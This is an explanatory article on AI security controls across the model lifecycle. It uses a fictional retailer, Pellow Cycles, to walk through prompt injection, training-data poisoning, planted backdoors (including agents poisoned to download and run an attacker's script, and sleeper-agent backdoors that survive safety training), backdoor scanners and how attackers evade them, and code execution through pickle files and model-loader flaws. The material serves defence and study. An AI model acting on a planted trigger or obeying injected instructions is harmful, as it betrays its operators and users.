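# Security controls across the AI lifecycle, including model marketplaces and model APIs

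## What are the parts of an AI system, and where can each be attacked?

AI security is the branch of computer security that protects AI models, and the systems built around them, from people who want to steal, corrupt, misuse or disable them. Most of these systems are now built around a large language model, a program that reads text and continues it one word fragment (or token) at a time. What the model does depends mainly on its weights, the numbers set during training. The system also has more familiar parts, such as databases, web servers and passwords, and an attacker can target any of them.

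Pellow Cycles, a fictional online seller of bicycle parts, wants an assistant to answer its customers' questions. Pellow downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run, from Hugging Face, the best-known marketplace for models. It then fine-tunes the model, training it further on three years of its own support tickets, and runs the result on a rented server. For harder questions, Pellow also pays for a hosted model API. Its software sends text to another company's servers and gets an answer, while the weights stay with that company. Customers use the assistant through a chat window on Pellow's website. The assistant passes each question to one of the two models, looks up orders and can issue small refunds.

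Neither half of this is unusual. The *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, includes worked scenarios about a small retailer with a shopping chatbot on a hosted API and a law firm that combines an open model with its confidential casework.

### The assets

An asset is anything worth protecting. Pellow's data assets include the tickets, which hold names and addresses, and the help pages that the assistant uses while it answers. An attacker might steal the tickets, or add to them to change how the fine-tuned model behaves. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) links the accuracy and integrity of AI results to the security of the data behind them.

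Pellow wrote a little of its code and took the rest from developers it doesn't know. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measures a stack of 48 open-source projects of the kind that production AI systems use. Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which pull in 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Pellow would need only part of this stack, which covers everything from data collection to monitoring, but its staff won't read even that part.

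The weights on Pellow's server started out public, but Pellow fine-tuned them on customers' correspondence. A model can memorise fragments of its training text, so a leak of the fine-tuned weights could expose some of that correspondence. The API provider's weights are a trade secret that Pellow never holds.

Another part is the system prompt, a standing set of instructions on tone, returns and refunds that Pellow's software puts in front of every conversation. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise developers to treat prompts as configuration that outsiders may recover, which means keeping passwords out of them.

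An API key is a long password that identifies Pellow to the provider, and anyone who copies it can spend Pellow's money. Logs record questions, answers and actions. Pellow needs them to reconstruct an attack, and they contain much the same private detail as the tickets. Several works class such records as assets in their own right, including *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), which lists audit logs, monitoring dashboards and experiment records as assets at every phase.

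Many of these assets leak through ordinary mistakes. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes inference servers (programs that run a model and answer requests) that their owners left open without a password, and configuration files that exposed an organisation's API keys to anyone on the web. Neither mistake has much to do with AI, but both matter because the software is new, changes quickly and often runs outside the hardened environments where a company keeps its older systems.

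### The stages and the parties

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) divides a system's life into five stages: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the American research organisation RAND, uses four. At Pellow, the design stage includes deciding whether the assistant may issue refunds. Development covers gathering the tickets, choosing the model, fine-tuning and testing. Deployment makes the assistant available to customers, and maintenance covers updating and monitoring it. At the end of the assistant's life, Pellow has to delete the weights and cancel the keys.

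Dividing the lifecycle into stages helps a defender because the people who can access the system change from one stage to the next. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) defines 32 stages, with a new one wherever there is a material change in who has access, what they can access, or how. Coarser schemes can hide these changes. "Poisoning", as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out, may mean tampering with the original training data, a fine-tuning set, a document the assistant looks up, or its stored memory, and a check on one of these does not protect the others.

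Pellow's assistant depends on the model developer that trained the open-weight model, the marketplace that hosts the file, the API provider that trained and runs a different model, Pellow itself as the application builder, and the users who type into the chat window. One organisation can hold several roles. ETSI counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so Pellow takes on a developer's duties as well as an operator's when it fine-tunes a model. Batzolis and colleagues observe that the organisation deploying a model typically cannot see the decisions made upstream, and Pellow has no way to find out most of what went into either of its models.

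Batzolis and colleagues group attackers by position. External adversaries have no legitimate access and work indirectly, such as by planting text on web pages that a developer will later collect. Insiders, such as a contractor who labels Pellow's tickets, can corrupt the material at its source. Intermediaries run the marketplaces or maintain the software packages that a model passes through. End users hold valid accounts and stay within the interface that Pellow built for them. A firewall is therefore little use against them, and Pellow has to check what they send, what comes back and what the assistant may do in between.

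### Basic security terms

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system's *attack surface* as every point on its edge where an attacker can try to get in, change something or take data out. If Pellow lets customers attach photographs to a chat, it adds a point to its attack surface. A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, limits or detects an attack, such as a cap on the number of messages each customer can send per minute.

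A trust boundary is a line where information or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. One lies between the text a stranger types into Pellow's chat window and the company's order database. Another lies between Pellow and the API provider. Finding these boundaries is a large part of threat modelling. *Practical AI Security* (No Starch Press) describes threat modelling as an exercise in which a team defines the system's boundaries, lists its assets and maps how data flows between them before an attacker does.

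A hash is a short string of characters that a standard procedure computes from a file. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they release, so Pellow can compute the hash of its download and compare it with the published one. A match shows that Pellow has the file the developer listed. It does not show that the file was harmless to begin with, and it shows little if an intruder could change the published hash along with the file.

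A digital signature guards against that kind of swap. The developer signs the file with a private key that nobody else holds, and Pellow checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who replaces both the file and its hash still cannot produce a valid signature without the private key, though Pellow needs a trustworthy way to learn which public key is the developer's. RAND also recommends hashes and signatures for training datasets and model code. According to Batzolis and colleagues, many models in circulation have no integrity check because there is no widely adopted standard.

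Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Pellow's assistant can read only the current customer's orders, and refunds above a modest limit go to a member of staff. ETSI requires least privilege wherever an AI system connects to other systems.

### How AI differs from ordinary software

Everything above would apply, with small changes, to a payroll system. Four properties of AI models make the defender's job different.

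A model's behaviour is learned, and nobody can work it out by reading the weights, whereas an engineer can read the code of Pellow's checkout page to see what it does with a card number. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artefacts, such as scripts and prompt templates, whose behaviour an expert can infer by inspection, from trained artefacts, where inspection alone is not enough. An outsider also cannot confirm a model's history by repeating its training, since a second run does not reproduce the same weights bit for bit. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed at a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Pellow is left with testing, which only samples behaviour. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour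 that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, can pass every test that lacks the trigger.

A model file may also be a program. According to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a shared model can carry computational logic along with its parameters, so an attacker can embed code that runs when someone loads or uses the model. Pickle, Python's built-in storage format, is notorious for this. Pellow's staff would hesitate before running an unknown program from the internet, but may not realise that opening a model can amount to the same thing. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. That is a tiny share, though a scan can miss malicious models it isn't built to detect.

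Instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares this with the old telephone network, which carried control tones on the same line as the caller's voice, so a person who could whistle the right note could control the switch. A new standard in the 1980s fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. A language model has no such separation. Pellow's system prompt, the customer's message and a retrieved help page arrive as one run of text, and the model predicts the next token from all of it.

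That opens the way to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions planted in the text it reads as if they came from its operator. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this weakness may never be fully fixed in the way that SQL injection, a similar-looking weakness in databases, was. He passes on a rule of thumb that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Pellow's assistant, reading a customer's message, should then be able to do only what the customer could have done through the website. The harm an injected sentence can do depends on those permissions. It may lead Pellow's assistant to issue a refund, whereas a chatbot with no tools may give an embarrassing reply.

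Finally, each answer is a sample of what the model can do, and an attacker who collects enough of them may be able to build an imitation. ETSI uses the term model extraction for querying a proprietary model to recreate or approximate it. Answers can also reveal private training text, which for Pellow means its tickets. ETSI's baseline includes rate limits as one control. These slow copying, but an attacker who pays for an account and asks sensible questions looks much like a legitimate customer.

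### Attacks and controls by stage

The table applies Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's stage-by-stage checklist to Pellow. It is organized by ETSI's five stages, and the retirement risks come from Batzolis and colleagues.

| Stage | What an attacker can reach | What is lost | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Little directly, but any excess permission granted now is available to attackers later | The limit on damage at every later stage | Threat modelling and least privilege |
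| Development: data and fine-tuning | Public web pages, support tickets, labels | Reliable behaviour; private details that the model memorises | Records of where data came from, with checks before training |
| Development: the downloaded model | Model files, loading code, software packages | Control of the machine that opens the file; trust in the model | Signed files, opened first in an isolated environment |
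| Deployment: the hosted API | The query interface; Pellow's key | The provider's model, through imitation; Pellow's money | Rate limits and protected keys |
| Deployment: Pellow's own server | Network connections and serving software | Computing time, fine-tuned weights, customer data | Authentication and prompt patching |
| Deployment: the assistant | Chat messages and any document the assistant reads | Customer records, unauthorised refunds | Least privilege, with human approval for costly actions |
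| Maintenance | Update channels, settings, logs | A working version; early warning of an attack | Fresh tests for each major update, monitoring, a known good version to restore |
| End of life | Old weights, live keys, abandoned marketplace names | Data still extractable from the weights; paid access; the trust attached to the old name | Secure deletion and cancelled keys |

The table simplifies by showing one control per row. RAND lists fifteen families of controls, and eleven of them, including access control, logging and supply-chain security, belong in all four of its stages. For example, Pellow has to restrict who can edit the tickets during fine-tuning and, months later, who can read the logs.

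The stages also form a loop. Companies commonly use conversations from a live system in the next round of training, and Batzolis and colleagues warn that hostile material collected this way can re-enter the training data. If Pellow fine-tunes again next spring on this year's chats, its training set will include text written by customers whose only access was the chat window.

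## How can a model be corrupted before it is released?

The developers of Pellow's two models almost certainly trained them on text that strangers posted to the web, and Pellow may train on its customers' chats. An attacker who plants material in either source can change what a model learns without access to the developer's computers. This is data poisoning, which ETSI defines as introducing malicious data into a training set to compromise a system's performance or behaviour. An attacker who breaks into those computers can alter the data, the code or the weights directly.

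### How poisoned text reaches a training set

Developers usually train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. In post-training, developers use much smaller, curated sets of examples to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Pretraining is easier for an outsider to influence because anyone can publish a web page.

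Early work on this route looked at the delay between listing a page and downloading it. Some large datasets consist only of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can buy a lapsed domain and put new content at an address still on the list. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that about $60 spent on such domains could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public dataset of this kind. The 2023 paper also described an attack on Wikipedia's official snapshots, which copy articles in a predictable, documented order. An attacker could change an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the change even if an editor undid it within minutes.

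A publisher can counter the first attack by listing a hash beside each address, so that a changed file fails the check. The check also rejects harmless changes, such as a resized photograph. A publisher can counter timed edits by reading pages in random order or by waiting until editors have had time to undo vandalism.

More recently, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance that a comment posted by a bot survives data cleaning and ends up in a training set. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers start from, and found comment sections on 3.4%. When they swapped real comments for planted ones in saved copies, 71.9% survived the step that extracts plain text. Of those, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying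 the three rates gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the final set has to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Planting text in advertisements failed because the crawler does not save their text. The estimate relies on one set of filters and on simulated posting, and real sites may block more bots than the saved pages show.

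Some opponents of AI already run tools that feed bad material to crawlers, and Zhang and colleagues traced the output of three of them. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves text and code that read normally but contain deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 66.5% of its code samples, yet 93.6% passed a public pipeline for selecting training code, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. The filters check a document's form but not whether its code is correct. Common Crawl already holds 564 documents from three addresses that Reddit users had disclosed, and one page reached FineWeb, a published training dataset. These quantities are tiny, but they show that such material can get into training data outside a laboratory.

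### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

During training, software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. An attacker can use this process to create a backdoor by writing training documents in which a chosen phrase always precedes a chosen behaviour. Each document strengthens the link between the two. The phrase rarely appears elsewhere, so clean documents do little to weaken that link. The model otherwise learns what it would have learned without the attack, and ordinary tests show normal results.

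*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how a harmless trigger, planted by the model's makers during pretraining, works inside Gaperon-8B. The trigger is nine tokens of Latin that switch the model's output from English to French. In the first 10% to 20% of the network's layers, attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) combine the nine tokens into one signal at the last position. That signal then travels separately from the activity that normally represents the text's language, so a defence that looks for ordinary signs of French in the middle layers misses the signal.

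Post-training may not remove a backdoor, because the curated examples do not contain the trigger and so seldom correct the model's response to it. In Anthropic's "sleeper agent" experiments of 2024, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. One of these was adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that it made the backdoors harder to detect.

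### How many documents a backdoor needs

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that the success of a poisoning attack depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as poisoning a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which made larger models look safer because they train on more data.

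In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to try to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in its input. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

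The team measured the attack's success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for models of every size, but 100 were not enough for the attack to work. The largest models were no better protected than the smallest, even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

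The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The table compares the constant count that the team found with the number of documents an attacker would need if poisoned documents had to make up the same share of the training data as they did for the smallest model. The last row applies the same calculation to a dataset far larger than any in the study.

| Training set | 250 documents as a share of it | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% |
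|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 40 billion (2-billion-parameter model) | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 140 billion (7-billion-parameter model) | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 260 billion (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| 10 trillion (extrapolation) | 0.000004% | about 208,000 |

A developer who collects more data therefore gets little protection from diluting the poisoned examples, and gives attackers more places to plant them. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

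Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, though, and the study did not test whether its pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a separate test, where the trigger switched the model's output language, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an AI agent download and run a script from an attacker's server. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. They gave each agent 32 tries at every test prompt and counted the prompts on which it downloaded and ran the script at least once. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent did so on 92.7% of prompts and the smallest on 13.1%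 when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in text that the agent read, even the largest agent did so on only 10.5% of prompts.

The file path is the more worrying trigger because the victim's own computer supplies it, and a filter cannot remove such paths without breaking ordinary work. Documents that stated the rule in plain prose, as a changelog or manual might, were both the most effective poison and the least conspicuous. They produced the 92.7% figure, while mock conversations showing an assistant obeying the trigger reached 3.2%.

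These results do not extend the 250-document finding to agents. In this experiment, 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using the rare string and a single training run, success fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. Planting a harmful action that survives post-training seems to take far more poisoned documents than planting gibberish, although even a 1.4% success rate could matter for an agent with many users.

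Planted opinions fade more readily during post-training. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments favouring one of two rival companies, again at 0.1% of tokens. Before post-training, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After post-training, the gap was 2.6 points. Larger models retained less of this effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained more of the effect they studied. One possible reason is that a general preference has no secret trigger, so ordinary post-training conversations can correct it.

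An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything does need to poison a certain share of the training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures how perplexity on clean text rises with the poisoned fraction, ε. The relative rise roughly follows a power law, Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it trains. If the training set grows tenfold and the number of poisoned documents stays the same, ε falls tenfold and the damage shrinks by a factor of 10^a. Poison Fountain's scattered errors resemble this kind of attack more than a backdoor, so its operators would have to publish more poisoned text to do the same damage as training sets grow.

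### Attacks on the training environment

An intruder on the training machines can bypass web filters. Developers train large models on clusters, groups of machines that share the work, and use scheduling software to assign jobs. If a developer leaves that software open to the internet without a password, as some owners have done with inference servers, an outsider can submit their own job. Depending on its permissions, the job may be able to read the training data or overwrite a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training.

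An intruder who steals a developer's password or access token gets that developer's permissions. The intruder can then add documents to the training data after it has been filtered, or change a line of the training script, and the logs will record the change under the developer's name.

Turning raw data into a published model takes many automated steps, including installing software packages, converting text into tokens and converting the finished weights to a release format. An attacker who tampers with one of these steps can change the result even if staff have checked every input. The attacker does not always need to change the weights, because the chat template published with them can also carry a planted instruction. A second team can often check ordinary software for tampering by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the two copies. Training does not repeat exactly, so this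 check works only for steps that produce the same output every time, such as format conversion.

RAND recommends protecting training environments and evaluation processes so that weaknesses do not spread into the finished product. Its controls from the development stage onwards include attestation, a verifiable statement of how a file was produced. For example, a build system can sign a record of the data, code and settings behind each checkpoint, although an intruder who controls that system can sign a false record.

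### What the controls stop and miss

| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sources and dates | Material of unknown origin; delay in finding which models used a bad source | Poison on a site with a good reputation |
| Hashes of data | Changes made after someone computed the hash | Anything harmful that was there before |
| Separate training environments | An intruder moving from office computers or a public website to the training machines | Poison inside datasets and packages that staff import themselves |
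| Access limits | Changes by people who don't need access; damage from most stolen accounts | Misuse by authorised staff; poison planted on the public web |
| Backdoor detection | Some backdoors that got past the other controls | Unusual triggers and attackers who train against the detector |

Pellow's staff need to review the ticket archive before they compute its hash, because the hash cannot flag text that a customer planted earlier.

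Source records are more useful when the developer uses them to decide what to collect. Graf and colleagues suggest processing comments separately from the main text of a page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They also suggest comparing successive copies of a page to find new comments and check them more closely. These measures would make their own attack harder but would do less to stop an attacker who owns the page.

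### Finding a backdoor in finished weights

Pellow cannot inspect the training data of the model it downloaded, so it would need a way to find a backdoor from the weights alone. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme on this problem from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, but loses accuracy on large models because the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It takes more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because the possible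 inputs are so numerous and a trigger can be as abstract as a topic. They also found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model.

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally precede a user's message and lets it write under 510 different settings. It then collects fragments that recur in the outputs and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model's answers less varied and very different from its usual ones. It also leaves a distinctive pattern in the attention heads, which process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner does not have to recover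 the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. It is less dependable when the hidden behaviour varies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so Pellow could scan its downloaded model but not the one behind the API. The tests also assume that the backdoor came from fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the scanner would find one planted among trillions of pretraining tokens.

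Some triggers are concepts, such as a user's profession or the current year, rather than specific phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover these triggers when they already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to find prompts close to the trigger of a hidden behaviour. The method trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. These prompts don't include the trigger, so the copy does not learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. One test model quoted a Harry Potter villain whenever a user gushed about the series. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked and scored 0.78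 for that model, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random order scored 0.18. For a model with a fixed trigger string, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for random order. The prompt collection deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, and an auditor whose collection has none would learn less.

A defender can also try to detect a backdoor when it is triggered. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a model that turns hostile when a short biography suggests that the user is a software engineer. The paper's method detected the backdoor almost perfectly, while two detectors based on the model's internal activity did little better than chance.

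Khilar's own method reads the suspect model's weights without running the model, which may be dangerous. It measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token, then compares the result with a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model. For a trigger beginning "Quartz ledger", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

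Attackers who knew the method defeated it. One attack avoided training the layers that Khilar reads and disguised the gap with other values, which cut recovery to 0 of 16. Another added Khilar's statistic as a penalty during training, and recovery fell to 0 of 2 at every strength tested, while the backdoor still worked every time. All these models had well under a billion parameters, so the 14 of 14 result is weak evidence about the much larger models that companies use.

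Some backdoors may also be impossible to detect. Khilar summarises proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient auditor, even one who has all the weights. The proofs do not cover an attacker who can only supply training data. Kaneko argues that if a model can learn a trigger from poisoned examples, an auditor can reconstruct that trigger from the model's weights. If that is right, a good enough detector could find a backdoor planted through poisoned web data, but an intruder on the training cluster may leave no evidence to find. To guard against such an intruder, the developer would have to rely on access limits and build records.

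## How can opening a downloaded model run an attacker's code?

Opening a model file can run an attacker's code on the computer, whereas a backdoored model does harm when someone uses it. The folder Pellow downloaded from Hugging Face contains the weights, a configuration file that describes the network's layers, settings for splitting text into tokens, a chat template and sometimes Python code. A loading library, such as Hugging Face's Transformers, reads these files and rebuilds the model in memory. If one of them can make the library run code, that code gets the same permissions as the person or program that opened the model. On Pellow's server, it could copy the API key, the support tickets and the password to the order database.

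### Pickle files

Deserialisation means turning a stored file back into working objects in a program's memory. Some formats store only values and leave the rebuilding to the program that reads them. A pickle file instead contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which Python carries out in order. One kind of instruction fetches a function by name from the software on the machine, and another calls it. Pickle needs both because a program can recreate some objects only by calling the function that makes them.

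A harmless pickle file could contain these instructions:

1. Fetch Python's built-in `print` function.
2. Take the text "Hello from the model file".
3. Call the function with that text.
4. Stop.

Anyone who loads this file sees the greeting on their screen. The file's author takes control at step 3, before the program has a model to inspect or test. An attacker would choose a more dangerous function and follow it with ordinary instructions that rebuild a working model, so the user notices nothing.

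*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular frameworks for building models. Each offers at least one format that lets a malicious file run code, and four use pickle somewhere. The paper cites earlier work that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months of monitoring.

PyTorch, one of the five, has a weights-only mode that still reads pickle files but accepts only tensors (blocks of numbers) and simple values, and blocks instructions that import anything else. The user then has to get the code that defines the network from somewhere else, and that code may be malicious too.

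### Code that comes with the model

A model's weights can't be used without code that specifies how to combine them. Early networks were stacks of standard layers, so a configuration file could list the layers and a software library supplied the code for each. A new design may use a form of attention, or a way of encoding word order, that no library contains yet. Its developers publish Python files with the weights so that users don't have to write that code from a description. DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open-weight model, came with such a file.

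Transformers is supposed to run such files only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. With this option on, the library downloads the repository's Python files and imports them as it sets up the model. Importing a Python file runs its author's code, which can read files and open network connections like any other program the user starts.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, looked for custom code in repositories on five hosting platforms. They found about 45,000 repositories with it, including 36,697 of about 2.1 million on Hugging Face (1.74%). The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, while all 42 repositories on OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub had it. The researchers identified most of these repositories by a tag or typical file names, so some may load without their custom code.

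The team then worked out which of the repositories' 128,487 Python files could run during loading, and kept 67,009. Three programs that search for insecure code each flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories. Many of the warnings were minor, and 78% of those from one program concerned a statement that developers use for internal checks. Another program's results were more serious, since about 65% of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe deserialisation. A fourth program looked for signs of malware, but most of its matches were to the signature of a 3D graphics format. These results show careless coding in a few thousand repositories and little sign of deliberate attacks, although new malware may not match any known pattern.

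Siddiq and colleagues also analysed 612 developer discussions about the flag and its PyTorch Hub equivalent. Some developers thought the flag only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning, which means always loading one fixed revision of a repository. Some refused to turn the flag on and edited the downloaded files by hand instead. The researchers searched for discussions that mentioned the flag, so their sample cannot show how common these misunderstandings are among all users.

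If Pellow pins a revision it has reviewed, an attacker who later takes over the publisher's account cannot change the code Pellow runs. As of October 2025, none of the five platforms provided a full sandbox, an isolated environment where custom code could run during loading, so Pellow would have to set up its own.

### Flaws in loading libraries

Users can leave the remote code flag off or turn on a framework's safe mode to block an attacker's code, but researchers keep finding ways around these settings. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in two formats whose documentation presented them as secure, and each flaw allowed a file to run code.

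Three of the flaws were in Keras, a framework for building neural networks. A Keras model file is an archive that describes the network in JSON, a plain text format. Lambda layers can contain Python code, which Keras's safe mode blocks by default. However, the JSON could also name an ordinary Python function as if it were a layer, and Keras would import and call it while rebuilding the network. Keras 3.9 limited imports to a short list of trusted modules, mostly its own. The researchers then built a model that used Keras's internal functions to turn safe mode off and run code. They also found that Keras ignored the safe mode setting, without warning, when it opened files in its older HDF5 format.

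The other three were in Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced for models made with the scikit-learn library. Skops lists any unfamiliar types in a file, and the user must approve them before the file loads. In two of the flaws, Skops checked one part of the file and acted on another, so a file could display a harmless name but call a dangerous function. The third flaw was in a tool for writing a model's documentation, which silently opened a file as a pickle if it was not a valid Skops archive. The maintainers of Keras and Skops have fixed all six flaws.

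A JSON model file becomes dangerous when a loader turns names in the file into working functions, since JSON cannot run anything by itself. A format that can describe more kinds of model gives an attacker more functions to try. Google's security team told the researchers that it would not treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary, because "models are code".

Users may not realise this. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they would be running several short scripts. With Keras's safe mode off, the average comfort rating was 4.5 out of 10, and 44 people worried about a model running arbitrary code. With safe mode on, the average rose to 7.8 and only 8 people were worried. The change is large, though the sample was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts.

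Hugging Face's own libraries had similar problems in 2026. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a flaw in Transformers that let a model run code even with the remote code flag off. The library copied every field in a model's configuration file into its settings, including one reserved for internal use. An attacker could use that field to name a package of optimised GPU code hosted on Hugging Face. Transformers would download and import the package without asking, which ran the attacker's code before the model had finished loading.

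The attack worked only on machines with an optional add-on called `kernels`, which is common where people run models on graphics processors. Pluto Security found that the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x and was open for 187 days, from August 2025 to March 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. In that time, users downloaded vulnerable versions about 232 million times and the add-on about 1.7 million times. These figures measure exposure, since a victim also had to load a malicious model.

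Hugging Face released a fix within ten days of the report, but mentioned it only briefly in the release notes. The public vulnerability record followed 81 days later. The fix was three months old when Underhill (2026) described the flaw in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* on 5 June. Pluto Security found that vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the fix. The fix blocks two internal fields and requires the remote code flag for optimised packages from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones covers only the dangers developers have thought of.

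In July, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reported several ways around the same flag in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating and similar models. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) attributes them all to Diffusers checking for custom code at one point and loading it at another. An attacker therefore had to make the loader find code that the check had missed. One way was to add a file with a particular name, which the loader looked for by mistake when the user had not asked for any custom code.

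Another way around the check was to change the repository's configuration between the check and the load, a gap of about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests. Few downloads would fall within that gap, but an attacker who briefly changed a popular repository might catch some. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) records a proof of concept for this attack but no active exploitation.

The check was also part of the download step, so Diffusers skipped it when a user opened a copy already on disk, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513*. A cautious team that downloaded a model, examined it and then loaded the local copy would have bypassed the check. Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May, moved the check to the step that loads the code.

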